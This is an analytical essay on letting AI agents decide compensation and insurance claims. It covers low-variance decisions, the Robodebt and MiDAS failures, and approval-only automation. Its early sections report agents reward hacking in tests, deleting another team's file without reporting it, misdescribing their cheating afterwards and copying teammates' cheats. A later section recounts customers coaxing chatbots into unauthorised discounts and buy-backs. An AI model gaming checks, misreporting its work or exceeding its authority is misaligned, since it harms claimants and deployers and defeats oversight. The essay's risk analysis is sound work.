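Besides failing at a task, an agent can satisfy the check its user has set without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the airline judged its agent by the number of claims it closed, the agent might refuse claims without opening the weather records.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents do this. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not file a report.

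OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, followed by its GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These scenarios aren't compensation claims, so 0.8% doesn't mean the airline should expect 800 cheated claims a year. But the worst rate is almost eighty times the best, so the choice of model could matter a great deal.

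Agents may not report that they have cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated in cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which looked for cheating with an automated monitor that may have missed some cases. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their answers further support the second half of premise 1, since a company can't rely on an agent's own account of its work.

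Cheating can also spread between agents, which would make the airline's errors correlated. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, although they rarely cheated when working alone. If an airline's agents read each other's case notes, the same shortcut could end up in thousands of files.

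### The newest models, and whether capability solves the problem

The newest models in the Princeton study date from April and May 2026, so the study does not show how consistently Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would decide the same claim. Both are clearly more capable than the models it tested, and GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate of under 1% is very good. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when the research group Epoch AI tried these two and four other models on its own work, none met its standard for employees. Epoch's research tasks are very different from airline claims, so an agent that does them badly could still be excellent at handling claims.

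Improving accuracy may eventually make agents reliable, because an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can safely report 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current models are far from perfect, and that researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. The second point is unconvincing for the airline. Harder benchmarks don't make its claims harder, so agents might master them while still failing at research.

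The objection is right about consistency. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its consistency score can't be lower than (2a−1)². This minimum is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, so a very accurate agent can't be very inconsistent.

A more accurate agent isn't necessarily better at distinguishing its errors from its correct decisions, however. It may be equally confident in both. Its remaining errors could also be worse. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheat no more often, because their methods may be more damaging and harder to detect.

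If the agent made only ten mistakes a year, or one in 10,000 claims, the airline could reasonably stop worrying about whether the mistakes were consistent. But to be 95% confident that the error rate was that low, it would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen claims and find no errors. If its clerks get 3% of claims wrong, they would wrongly disagree with even a perfect agent about 900 times during that check, and somebody would have to work out who was right each time.

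## What a low-variance decision is and why it is easier to automate

The phrase "low-variance decision" has no settled definition. In statistics, variance measures how widely results spread around their average, but several things about a decision can vary. The phrase could mean that errors all do roughly the same small amount of harm, that the right answer hardly depends on the particulars of the case, or that the system gives the same answer every time it handles the same case.

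### Three meanings that come apart

Suppose a café chain lets an agent give customers who complain a voucher worth up to €10, so no mistake can cost more than €10. But whether a customer deserves anything depends on what happened at the counter, and the agent might offer €3 the first time it reads a complaint and €8 the second.

Suppose a court lets an agent reject appeals against eviction that arrive after a 14-day deadline. The decision depends only on when the 14 days began and when the appeal arrived. But if the agent wrongly rejects an appeal, the tenant could lose their home, and a language model that counts the days itself may get the count right on one run and wrong on the next.

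A program that rejects every application for a disability benefit is consistent, but the right decision still depends on each applicant's health, and a wrong one may leave somebody without an income.

These properties weaken different premises of the argument for keeping a person in charge. A narrow range of possible harm weakens premise 2 (some errors do serious harm that is hard to undo), provided the range starts near zero. If every error cost somebody €1 million, the range would be very narrow, but the decision would still be dangerous.

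If a few recorded facts settle the answer, premise 1 is weaker because the agent has less to get wrong. Premise 5 is also weaker, because a reviewer could only look up the same facts and apply the same rule. Cen and Raghavan's worry about people who are exceptions to a rule applies much less too. For example, if the law makes a payment depend only on distance and delay, hardly anyone is an exception.

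Consistency weakens only the second half of premise 1, because auditors can more easily find an error that an agent makes every time it handles the same kind of claim. Premise 3 still holds, because the deployer owes the money however simple the decision was.

A little mathematics shows why the first two properties belong together. Let p be the probability that a decision is wrong and S the cost of a wrong decision. If correct decisions cost nothing, the variance of the cost per decision is:

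p·Var(S) + p(1−p)·E[S]²

Here E[S] is the average cost of an error and Var(S) is the variance of that cost. When a few facts determine the answer, p is usually small. When the possible cost is small and varies little, E[S] and Var(S) are also small. If the airline's agent gets 1% of claims wrong and every error costs €300, the first term is zero and the second is 891, so the standard deviation is about €30 per claim. If one error in 1,000 costs €500,000 instead, the standard deviation rises to about €1,580, even though the agent is equally accurate.

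Consistency is not part of the formula. Whether an agent would repeat a decision does not affect the cost of a mistake, and an agent can be consistently wrong. Consistency is also a property of the system rather than the decision, so the airline could gain or lose it by switching models. The most useful definition therefore combines the first two meanings: a low-variance decision is one whose right answer follows from a few recorded facts and whose possible cost, if wrong, lies in a narrow range.

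### How much a late flight is worth

The amount owed for a late flight fits this definition well. The reform text published by the Council of the EU (2026) specifies how to measure the distance and the delay. The distance is the shortest route over the Earth's surface between the first departure point and the final destination, ignoring any connection. The delay normally runs from the arrival time on the original ticket to the moment the aircraft reaches its stand and sets its parking brakes. If the airline rescheduled the flight at least 14 days ahead, the delay runs from the new time instead.

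The airline has all of these facts in its records, and a wrong answer costs at most €600 per passenger. A program that used only distance would still get some cases wrong. A journey from Tenerife to Helsinki is well over 3,500 km, so the program would pay €600, but the passenger is owed €400 because both airports are in the EU. A programmer who has read the rule can foresee this case and test for it.

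The program must also apply the right version of the law. The reform now appears likely to apply later than mid-2027. The claims company SkyRefund says in *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026) that the EU published the regulation on October 2, 2026, and that most of it applies from October 23, 2027. Flights disrupted before then fall under the existing rules.

The amounts stay the same, but the threshold changes slightly. Today a delay of exactly three hours is enough, whereas the reform requires a longer one. Under a 2014 ruling by the Court of Justice, a flight counts as having arrived when one of its doors opens. If an aircraft parks 2 hours 58 minutes late and opens its doors four minutes later, its passengers qualify under the existing rules but will not under the new ones. The decision therefore also depends on the date of the flight, which is on record.

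The airline can choose whether to pay half in the €600 band, but it can make that choice once, as a policy, and apply it to everyone.

### Whether the airline is excused

Deciding whether "extraordinary circumstances" excuse the airline is harder to automate. Most entries in the reform's new list of examples come with conditions, so the answer often can't simply be looked up. Bad weather counts only if it is "incompatible with the safe operation of the flight". A strike by the airline's own staff counts only if public authorities alone can satisfy their demands.

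For unlisted events, somebody has to judge case by case whether they are inherent in the airline's normal activity. Even for a listed event, the airline bears the burden of proof on both causation and reasonable measures, according to the recitals in the Council of the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

Causation alone can be hard to establish. Agence Europe's *Air passenger compensation* reports a Court of Justice ruling about a charter company whose earlier flight had been affected by an extraordinary circumstance. The company could not use that circumstance to excuse the next flight's delay if its own free decision was the determining cause. Suppose a storm makes an aircraft two hours late in the morning, and the airline then holds the afternoon flight for another two hours to wait for connecting passengers. Weather records confirm the storm, but they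 don't show which of the two delays was decisive.

So one claim can contain a low-variance question about the amount and a harder one about the excuse.

An agent may also decide that extraordinary circumstances caused a disruption before any passenger has made a claim. The reform requires airlines to tell passengers who "may have a right to compensation" how to claim, and to do so within 96 hours of the end of the journey. SkyRefund's lawyers warn that an airline that blames extraordinary circumstances need not tell passengers anything. SkyRefund makes money from disputed claims, and a court might read the duty more broadly. But if its lawyers are right, an agent that wrongly blames the weather could leave every passenger on a flight unaware that they have a valid claim.

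### Late trains and broken broadband

Some compensation schemes avoid the problem by paying whatever the cause. Train companies in Great Britain typically refund 25% of a single fare for a delay of 15 to 29 minutes, 50% for 30 to 59 minutes and all of it for an hour or more, even if a storm brought down the power lines. Some pay certain ticket holders automatically. In the EU, by contrast, railways have been able to refuse compensation for delays caused by extraordinary circumstances since 2023, so the cause can be disputed. Whether a delay claim is a low-variance decision can therefore depend on the country's compensation rules.

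British broadband and landline companies in a scheme run by the telecoms regulator, Ofcom, also pay fixed sums. When the scheme began in 2019, they paid £8 a day for a fault that lasted more than two working days after the customer reported it, and £25 when an engineer missed an appointment. The amounts have since risen with inflation. The customer has to report the fault but does not have to claim the money.

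Airline passengers have to claim what they are due, and Euroconsumers' *Air Passenger Rights Regulation arrives but frustrations will remain* cites a European Commission figure that only half of them do. The consumer group wanted airlines to send out pre-filled forms, but legislators did not require it.

The airline could make nearly all its claims low-variance by giving up its excuse and paying everyone whose flight was late enough. Whether this is sensible depends on how much the extra payments would cost compared with examining the claims. If 10,000 claims a year involve thunderstorms and average €300, paying them all would cost up to €3 million. Examining them at ten minutes each would take clerks about 1,700 hours, or one full-time job, so the airline will want to keep its excuse. A train company has much less reason to check whether the weather caused a delay when the refund is £4.

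### Where German law and Anthropic draw the line

German law makes a similar distinction. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, or VwVfG), in force since 2017, allows an administrative decision to be fully automated only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Discretion is the freedom to choose what to do once the facts are clear, such as whether to order a homeowner to tear down an illegal extension. A margin of judgement is the freedom to decide whether a vague condition is met. Examiners grading an oral exam have this freedom, and courts largely defer to them.

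The test in Section 35a is similar to the requirement that a few facts settle the answer, but not quite the same. German courts fully review most vague legal terms, such as "reliable" when applied to a trader. In law, such a term has one right answer and leaves no margin of judgement, even though two sensible officials might well disagree about it. Section 35a would therefore not by itself stop a legislature from letting a computer decide whether a trader is reliable. It also does not limit how much harm a wrong decision may do.

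The same Act partly makes up for this by requiring the authority to take into account any relevant facts a person supplies that the automated procedure would have missed. German tax returns have a field for such facts, and filling it in sends the return to an official.

Anthropic has a comparable exclusion for fixed rules, which waives the usual human review if the model applies a rule or formula and "exercises no judgment about the individual". Calculating a housing benefit from a recorded income and the number of children would presumably qualify, but deciding whether two flatmates are a couple, and should therefore receive less, would not.

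The exclusion also applies however much harm a decision could cause. It covers a formula that determines someone's entire pension as well as one that determines a €10 refund, so Anthropic's fixed-rule decisions are a broader group than low-variance ones. This is somewhat reasonable, because a reviewer who may not depart from a formula can do little except redo the arithmetic. But someone must then check the formula itself before the first decision, and the exclusion does not require this check.

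### Whether a language model is needed

A decision that follows from a fixed rule rarely needs a language model. A programmer can write the airline's compensation rules in a few dozen lines of ordinary code. The code gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run, and a lawyer can review it line by line. The programmer can also test the code on both sides of every boundary, for instance with journeys of 1,500 and 1,501 km. Using a language model for the same calculation would add a chance of error without any benefit.

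The model is more useful before and after the calculation. A passenger may write only that she got home from Rome four hours late last Friday and wants her money. The model can find her booking, pass the flight number to the code and write a clear reply with the result. The main remaining risk is that it picks the wrong flight and the code calculates the compensation for that one instead. The airline can easily reduce this risk by asking the passenger to confirm the flight and date.

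The model can also detect details that the code would miss. If the passenger adds that staff turned her away from an earlier flight because it was overbooked, she may have a separate claim, and the agent can send her message to a clerk. If the agent also judges whether to believe her, it is no longer applying a fixed rule.

### A mistake that every decision shares

Low variance has an obvious weakness, which is that a system can be consistently wrong. Statisticians distinguish variance from bias, the gap between the average result and the correct one. For a sum of money, the two add up to the average squared error:

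average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose 10,000 passengers are each owed €250. One program pays the right amount on average, with a standard deviation of €50. Another always pays €200. Both have an average squared error of 2,500. But the first program's overpayments and underpayments largely cancel out, so its total will probably be within €10,000 of the €2.5 million owed. The second program will underpay by €500,000 in total.

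The first program is still unfair to the passengers it underpays, but anyone who ran the same claim through it twice would see that something was wrong. The second program would give the same result both times, so this test would not reveal any errors it makes.

Two governments have made mistakes of this kind on a very large scale by using ordinary software, not language models, to apply a fixed rule to income records.

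### Robodebt

Australia pays many social security benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, a scheme that became known as Robodebt checked for overpayments by comparing the income people had reported with tax office records, which gave totals for much longer periods.

If the figures didn't match, the department asked the recipient to explain. If the recipient didn't reply or couldn't account for the difference, the system divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period. It did the same when a recipient confirmed the tax office's figure for the year, even if that figure was correct.

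In a simplified example of the error, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. For the other 13 fortnights she has no work and correctly receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight, which would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100. The system averages her A$26,000 in earnings over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 in each. At that income her benefit would have been A$150, so the system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850.

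Income averaging is accurate if someone's earnings never change. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for a royal commission (a public inquiry), writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that this is unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs. It is especially unlikely for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. He considers averaging completely inconsistent with the policies Australian governments had developed since the 1980s. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he warned about averaging in 2017, when he could hardly believe the government was doing it.

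Averaging predated Robodebt, but the checks around it changed, according to extracts from the commission's report published by Self-Employed Australia. Previously, compliance officers had examined the file, spoken to recipients and used their legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, the department could act on the tax data without confirmation from anyone. Recipients had to provide details that contradicted the data or face a debt and possibly an automatic 10% penalty.

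*Accountability and justice*, which argued for a royal commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, about A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some people went without food or took their own lives as a result.

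The government stopped relying solely on averaged income in November 2019. According to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, it decided in 2020 to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Robodebt therefore has no error rate comparable to the airline's. Some recipients had probably been overpaid, but averaging could not show who they were or how much they owed.

Besides refunding or cancelling the debts, the government paid victims about A$112 million in 2022. The Federal Court approved another A$475 million on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, which would average A$3,800 each. The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, considerably more than the debts it had tried to raise.

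### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). From October 2013 to August 2015, the system searched for people who had claimed unemployment benefits while hiding their earnings. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes an "income-spreading" formula that averaged a claimant's income over a quarter and assigned the average to every week of that quarter.

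Suppose a man earns $1,300 a week for nine weeks, then loses his job and claims benefits for the last four weeks of the quarter. MiDAS would divide his $11,700 by the quarter's 13 weeks and treat him as having earned $900 in each week he was out of work.

MiDAS went further than Robodebt because it also accused people of fraud. According to Justia's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, fraud under Michigan law requires an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission that led to an overpayment. The system sent claimants a questionnaire and fed the results into logic trees, which are chains of fixed yes-or-no rules. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), failing to return the questionnaire or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud. MiDAS could then generate the notice and begin collecting the money automatically.

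The penalty could be four times the overpayment. If the man in the example had received $362 a week, the state's maximum at the time, he would have faced a demand for $1,448 in benefits plus a penalty of $5,792.

Journalists and academics often say that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time. The figure comes from an early part of the state's review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December of that year. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the numbers behind it: reviewers had overturned 20,965 of the first 22,427 findings they examined, out of 53,633. The agency later published fuller results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which cover the findings that nobody had appealed:

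| How the agency decided | Fraud findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, this means the reviewers reversed about 70% of the findings. That is below 93% but still dreadful for accusations of fraud.

The comparison doesn't show that the investigators halved the error rate. The agency did not refer cases at random, so the investigators may have received the ones with better evidence. They also worked with the same bad formula. In May 2017, when the agency had reviewed about half of the cases with some staff involvement, it explained the reversals in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor had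 since disallowed. Another 15% came about because the agency finally reached the claimant and learned something new.

A reversal also doesn't mean that the claimant had been paid correctly. According to the agency's final account, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. The reversals therefore reflect worse on the fraud accusations than on the search for overpayments. Whether someone lied on purpose is among the highest-variance questions a benefits agency faces, and the programmers had turned it into a rule about unreturned forms.

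The agency ended fully automated fraud findings in August 2015 and said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Claimants then won another $20 million in a settlement. The University of Michigan (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and that they had waited nearly nine years for the settlement money.

### Whether these were low-variance decisions

Someone who favours automating low-variance decisions could reply that neither scheme's decisions were low-variance. The harm from an error ranged from a small debt to ruin. The recorded facts also didn't settle the answer, because it legally depended on what people had earned in a particular fortnight or week, and the systems had only the total for a longer period. This was like the airline calculating each passenger's delay from the route's average delay over the past year.

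This reply is correct, but the officials who ran the schemes could easily have missed it, because their programs needed only a few numbers and always gave a definite answer. A decision can look low-variance because the rule ignores the differences between people's cases. Applying Robodebt's formula required no judgement about any individual, so Anthropic's fixed-rule exclusion, taken literally, would have covered a model that applied it. The scheme was unlawful, however, and Anthropic separately bans illegal uses. The test has to be whether the facts on record determine the answer the law requires, rather than the program's answer.

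Decisions that pass this test limit the harm to each person, but the same mistake can still affect many people. Suppose the airline's programmer sets the threshold at four hours instead of three, and 10,000 passengers a year arrive between three and four hours late. The airline wrongly refuses all of them. None loses more than €600, but together they lose about €3 million.

Such a mistake is easy to find and correct. Anyone who knows the law could expose it with one test claim for a flight that was three and a half hours late. Once the airline had corrected the threshold, it could search its records for every passenger whose delay fell between the old threshold and the new one, and pay them without reassessing any case. If 300 clerks had each misjudged a few claims involving thunderstorms, the airline would have to reopen the files one by one to find the affected passengers.

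But someone has to be willing to look for errors and act on them. Robodebt's main flaw was simple enough for an outsider to identify in 2017. The scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going for almost three more years.

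## Decisions that can only benefit the customer

Robodebt and MiDAS both used software to take money from people. If the same faulty formula could only have awarded money, it would have wasted public funds, but nobody would have received a demand for a debt they didn't owe. For this reason, the airline could let its agent pay every claim it classifies as valid and pass the rest to clerks, who alone could refuse them.

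### Why a wrong payment is different

If the agent pays €250 to a passenger who was owed nothing, the airline loses that money. The airline chose to use the agent, and the payment appears in its accounts. A wrongful refusal costs the passenger €250, even though the passenger had no say in that choice.

A wrong refusal also exposes the airline to legal action, while a passenger who gets everything she is owed has nothing to sue over. American health insurers already face lawsuits over automated refusals. According to Reed Smith, a federal court in California let part of one case proceed. Webber Wentzel's *When AI rejects insurance claims* reports that in another case, over the nH Predict tool, a court ordered the insurer in March 2026 to hand over some documents on how it developed and used the tool. Schwarcz (2026), in *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI*, argues that insurers cause a distinct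 procedural injury when they deny, reduce or delay claims without meaningful human review. If courts agreed, a policyholder might have a complaint even when the refusal was correct.

Premise 1 can still hold for payments, since the agent may pay the wrong claims without knowing it. But premises 2 and 3 mostly fail, so the airline can decide whether to review payments by comparing costs. Suppose the agent pays 70,000 of the airline's 100,000 claims, averaging €300, and 1% of those payments are wrong. The errors cost €210,000. If a clerk costs €30 an hour, a ten-minute review costs €5, so checking all 70,000 payments would cost €350,000, more than it would save even if the clerks caught every error. The airline can reasonably accept the smaller loss because the money is its own. It couldn't defend wrongful refusals this way, because its passengers would bear the loss while it saved on clerks.

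The other 30,000 claims would take the clerks 5,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs instead of ten.

### Favourable decisions that need judgement

A wholly favourable decision gives the person everything they asked for, without conditions. It doesn't have to be low-variance. Suppose a surgeon asks a health insurer to approve a back operation costing $90,000. Two doctors might disagree about whether the patient needs it. But if an agent wrongly approves the operation, the patient gets the treatment her surgeon recommended and the insurer pays for it.

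Refusing compensation for a flight that landed two hours late is a low-variance decision, because the arrival time settles whether compensation is due and little money is at stake, but it does not favour the passenger. An agent that can only approve claims, by contrast, can be wrong quite often without harming the claimants.

The surgery example depends on a doctor having recommended the operation. An agent that approved a dangerous drug at the patient's own request could injure her.

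### Anthropic's exemption

Anthropic includes this safeguard in its usage policy. Where the law allows, the policy waives human review for four kinds of wholly favourable decision:

- paying an insurance claim
- approving coverage or prior authorization (an insurer's advance agreement to pay) for care that a clinician has ordered
- granting eligibility for a healthcare service or programme
- granting or continuing a public benefit or service

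A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions does not count as a decision that can only benefit the customer. The company may still have to tell the customer that it used AI.

The exemption does not cover loans, tenancies or jobs, although the policy treats decisions about all three as high-risk. That seems right, because a loan can ruin a borrower who cannot repay it, and hiring one applicant usually means rejecting others.

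### State laws on refusals by AI

Several American states have drawn a similar line in health insurance. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts more than a dozen states with rules on AI in coverage decisions, seven of which passed new laws in 2026. The laws now in force include:

- **California.** AI and other software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024). The law also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional, which could arguably cover approvals too.
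- **Texas.** The Texas Legislature banned the use of automated systems to make an adverse decision on medical necessity "wholly or partly", for health plans issued or renewed since January 1, 2026. The definition includes systems that only recommend a decision, so a doctor who follows a machine's advice to refuse might break the law. Fraud detection is exempt.
- **Washington.** Since June 11, 2026, algorithms may approve care but may not refuse it as medically unnecessary without human review. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), a licensed professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.
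- **Arizona.** Since mid-2026, an insurer's medical director must individually review every refusal based on medical necessity. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires "independent medical judgment" and forbids relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.
- **Iowa.** Since July 1, 2026, AI may carry out the initial review, but the Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* forbids using it as the sole basis to deny, delay or downgrade a request. A qualified reviewer or clinical peer must make the refusal, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).
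- **Alabama.** Since October 1, 2026, insurers may not leave coverage decisions to AI alone and must disclose its use, according to Becker's' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).
- **Nebraska and Maryland.** Nebraska bars reviewers from basing coverage decisions solely on an AI algorithm, Mondaq reports. Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) lists both among four states that passed bills in 2025 to stop insurers from using AI to refuse care.
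- **Indiana.** Since July 1, 2026, AI alone may not downcode a claim, which means paying it as if the provider had billed for a cheaper service. A health professional must review the change, according to RISE.

Laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect in January 2027, and one in Illinois in 2028.

Like Anthropic, some of these states treat a partial approval as a form of refusal. From January 2027, when an insurer in Washington approves a less intensive service than the one requested, its electronic system must label this an adverse decision, which the patient can appeal.

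A good reason to let a machine approve care but not refuse it is that the insurer pays for a wrong approval, while the patient suffers from a wrong refusal. Tina Orwall, who sponsored the Washington law, instead argued that only doctors should refuse care because they have taken an oath to do no harm, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). The oath doesn't explain why a machine may approve care.

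This reason applies equally to claims for a burgled flat or a damaged car, but the state laws above cover only health insurance. A Florida bill would have also required human review of refusals by workers' compensation carriers and other insurers, but it died in March 2026, according to the Florida Senate's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026). KFF Health News reports that a presidential executive order is intended to pre-empt most state regulation of AI, so the existing laws may also face a federal challenge.

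### An insurer that pays automatically

The American insurer Lemonade, which has about three million customers, promised to let AI pay claims but not refuse them before any of these laws existed. Lemonade (2021) wrote in a blog post that it had never let AI reject claims automatically and never would. Its reasons were that AI can be biased against some communities and doesn't always give the same answer.

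Lemonade's customers file a claim by chatting with a bot called AI Jim. If the bot approves the claim, it pays within seconds. Otherwise, it assigns the claim to a specialist based on expertise and workload. Lemonade's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to US regulators, states that the bot takes 96% of first reports of a loss without human help and that the company has automated about 55% of claims. A Lemonade page for customers gives the share handled instantly as only about 40%, perhaps because that figure is older or more narrowly defined.

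According to the annual report, the bot also often pays or declines claims within seconds, which is hard to reconcile with the 2021 promise. Perhaps the bot declines only claims that a fixed rule excludes, such as a loss smaller than the deductible. The figures are good evidence that an insurer can automate a large share of its claims, but they don't show that a person makes every refusal.

Not every insurer tries to separate the two. Lloyds Bank's *Automated decisions* tells insurance customers in Britain that the bank makes some decisions on how to settle claims without human involvement, and that they can ask for a review afterwards.

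### Payments that still harm the customer

Suppose a passenger asks for €250 after a delayed flight from Frankfurt to Athens, but the distance entitles her to €400. If the agent pays €250, she gets everything she asked for and still loses €150. The agent should compare the payment with the sum due, not the sum requested. The airline can calculate the sum due with a few lines of code, but an insurer can't value a flooded kitchen that way.

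The agent might also offer the €400 "in full and final settlement". If the passenger had paid €180 for a hotel room that the airline should have provided, accepting the offer could stop her from recovering that money. An approval with that condition is not wholly favourable by Anthropic's definition.

A payment made by mistake can also become a debt. If an agent wrongly awards someone a benefit of €600 a month and the authority reclaims it a year later, that person owes €7,200 that they have probably spent. A deployer that lets an agent approve claims alone should therefore give up the right to reclaim what the agent pays by mistake, except in cases of fraud. Washington's law offers similar protection for medical care. According to Washington Senate Democrats, insurers mostly cannot withdraw coverage they have already authorised.

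### Customers who manipulate the agent

A small British firm used a chatbot to answer customers' questions outside working hours, and it caused no trouble for more than six months. Then a customer spent an hour chatting with it. He got it to demonstrate its arithmetic, moved on to percentages, and then asked about discounts on an imaginary order. The chatbot offered him 25% off, eventually raised this to 80%, and invented a discount code.

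As Hinojosa recounts, the firm's system did not accept the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The story comes from the owner's February 2026 Reddit post, which put the order at more than £8,000. If that was the full price, the discount would have cost the firm at least £6,400.

The chatbot had no authority to offer discounts, but the firm might still have been bound by the chatbot's promise. The ordering system helped the firm by rejecting the code. Flattery could not change that, but a customer might have talked the chatbot out of an instruction never to offer discounts.

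The loss from a wrong payment is predictable only if the customer cannot influence the amount. A chatbot at BMW Toronto agreed to buy back a customer's car, and the dealership blamed the chatbot for a $7,000 pricing mistake. Carscoops reports that the dealership honoured the offer after media attention.

Fraud is harder to budget for than ordinary error because people look for a weakness and then exploit it repeatedly. Suppose someone discovers that the airline's agent accepts a certain kind of forged boarding pass. With 200 false claims averaging €300, they could collect €60,000 without any payment exceeding €600. If the agent wrongly pays 1% of claims in a trial, that rate may rise once customers know a machine is paying, whereas they have no reason to seek wrongful refusals. Lemonade uses facial recognition to flag claims that one person submits under different identities, which human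 investigators then review.

### Harm to other people

An insurer's overpayments eventually come out of its customers' premiums. If it overpays by 1%, a customer with a €300 annual premium might pay up to €3 more. But if clerks checked the claims instead, premiums would have to cover their wages, so customers may still pay less overall.

The harm is more serious when money or places are limited. If a hardship fund has €50,000 left and its agent approves the first fifty requests for €1,000, the next tenant may lose their home because someone who needed the money less applied earlier. Anthropic's exemption sensibly does not cover deciding who comes first on a medical waiting list.

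A payment can also harm the insurer's own customer. If a motor insurer pays another driver's claim, it in effect accepts that its customer caused the accident, and it may raise his premium. The claimant benefits, but the customer might reasonably want a person to look at the evidence before the insurer pays.

### Clerks who see only doubtful claims

When the agent can only approve claims, the clerks see only the ones it didn't approve. In *When life hands you lemons, a computer judges you*, the law firm Bricker Graydon raises the concern that this could bias Lemonade's staff against the customers who filed those claims. The firm also asks whether the system might be more likely to send claims to staff when the customer speaks English as a second language. Those customers would then wait longer, even if Lemonade eventually paid all their claims.

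Suppose 80% of the airline's claims are valid. If the agent pays 70,000 claims and 1% of those payments are wrong, only 36% of the 30,000 claims it passes on are valid. Clerks who notice this might start to assume that a claim should be refused. If they refused everything, they would be right almost two-thirds of the time, but more than 10,000 passengers would lose money they were owed.

Requiring a person to make every refusal does not prevent this. In 2022, doctors at the health insurer Cigna used an algorithm-based process to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Washington Senate Democrats.

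The airline could give the clerks a more balanced mix of claims by adding 10,000 that the agent has already paid, without telling them which ones. About half the claims would then be valid. The extra reviews would take about 1,700 hours, but they would help the airline estimate how many of the agent's payments are wrong, without delaying any passenger's payment.

### What a payment cap can do

With a payment cap, the agent can pay up to a fixed amount and must pass larger payments to a person. If a share p of the agent's payments is wrong and a review costs c, reviewing a payment of x saves money when p·x is greater than c. The cap should therefore be c/p. For the airline, a review costs €5 and 1% of payments are wrong, so the cap should be €500. This assumes that large payments are wrong as often as small ones and that clerks catch every error. If clerks catch only half of the errors, the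 cap should be €1,000.

A cap would have limited the dealership's loss in Toronto, and it would limit any discount a customer could talk a chatbot into, if ordinary software enforces it. It also sends some straightforward €600 claims to the clerks, which makes them a little less likely to assume that a claim sent to them should be refused.

But a cap on each payment would not stop the 200 false claims. To stop those, the airline also needs to limit payments to any one bank account and the daily total. Its claims average about €82,000 a day, so it could pause the agent once the day's payments reach €200,000. A day of mass cancellations might also trigger the pause, and passengers would then have to wait while someone checked.

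A cap does not protect a customer from receiving too little, signing away another claim or having to repay the money later. It could even cause an underpayment if an agent with a €500 limit settles a €600 claim for €500 instead of passing it on. The airline therefore also needs code that blocks any payment smaller than the law requires.

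## What human review adds and when it fails

Letting only clerks refuse claims won't protect passengers unless the clerks decide well. Premise 5 (human review would prevent enough errors to be worth its cost) also depends on clerks still deciding well when a machine has already proposed an answer.

### How much experts disagree

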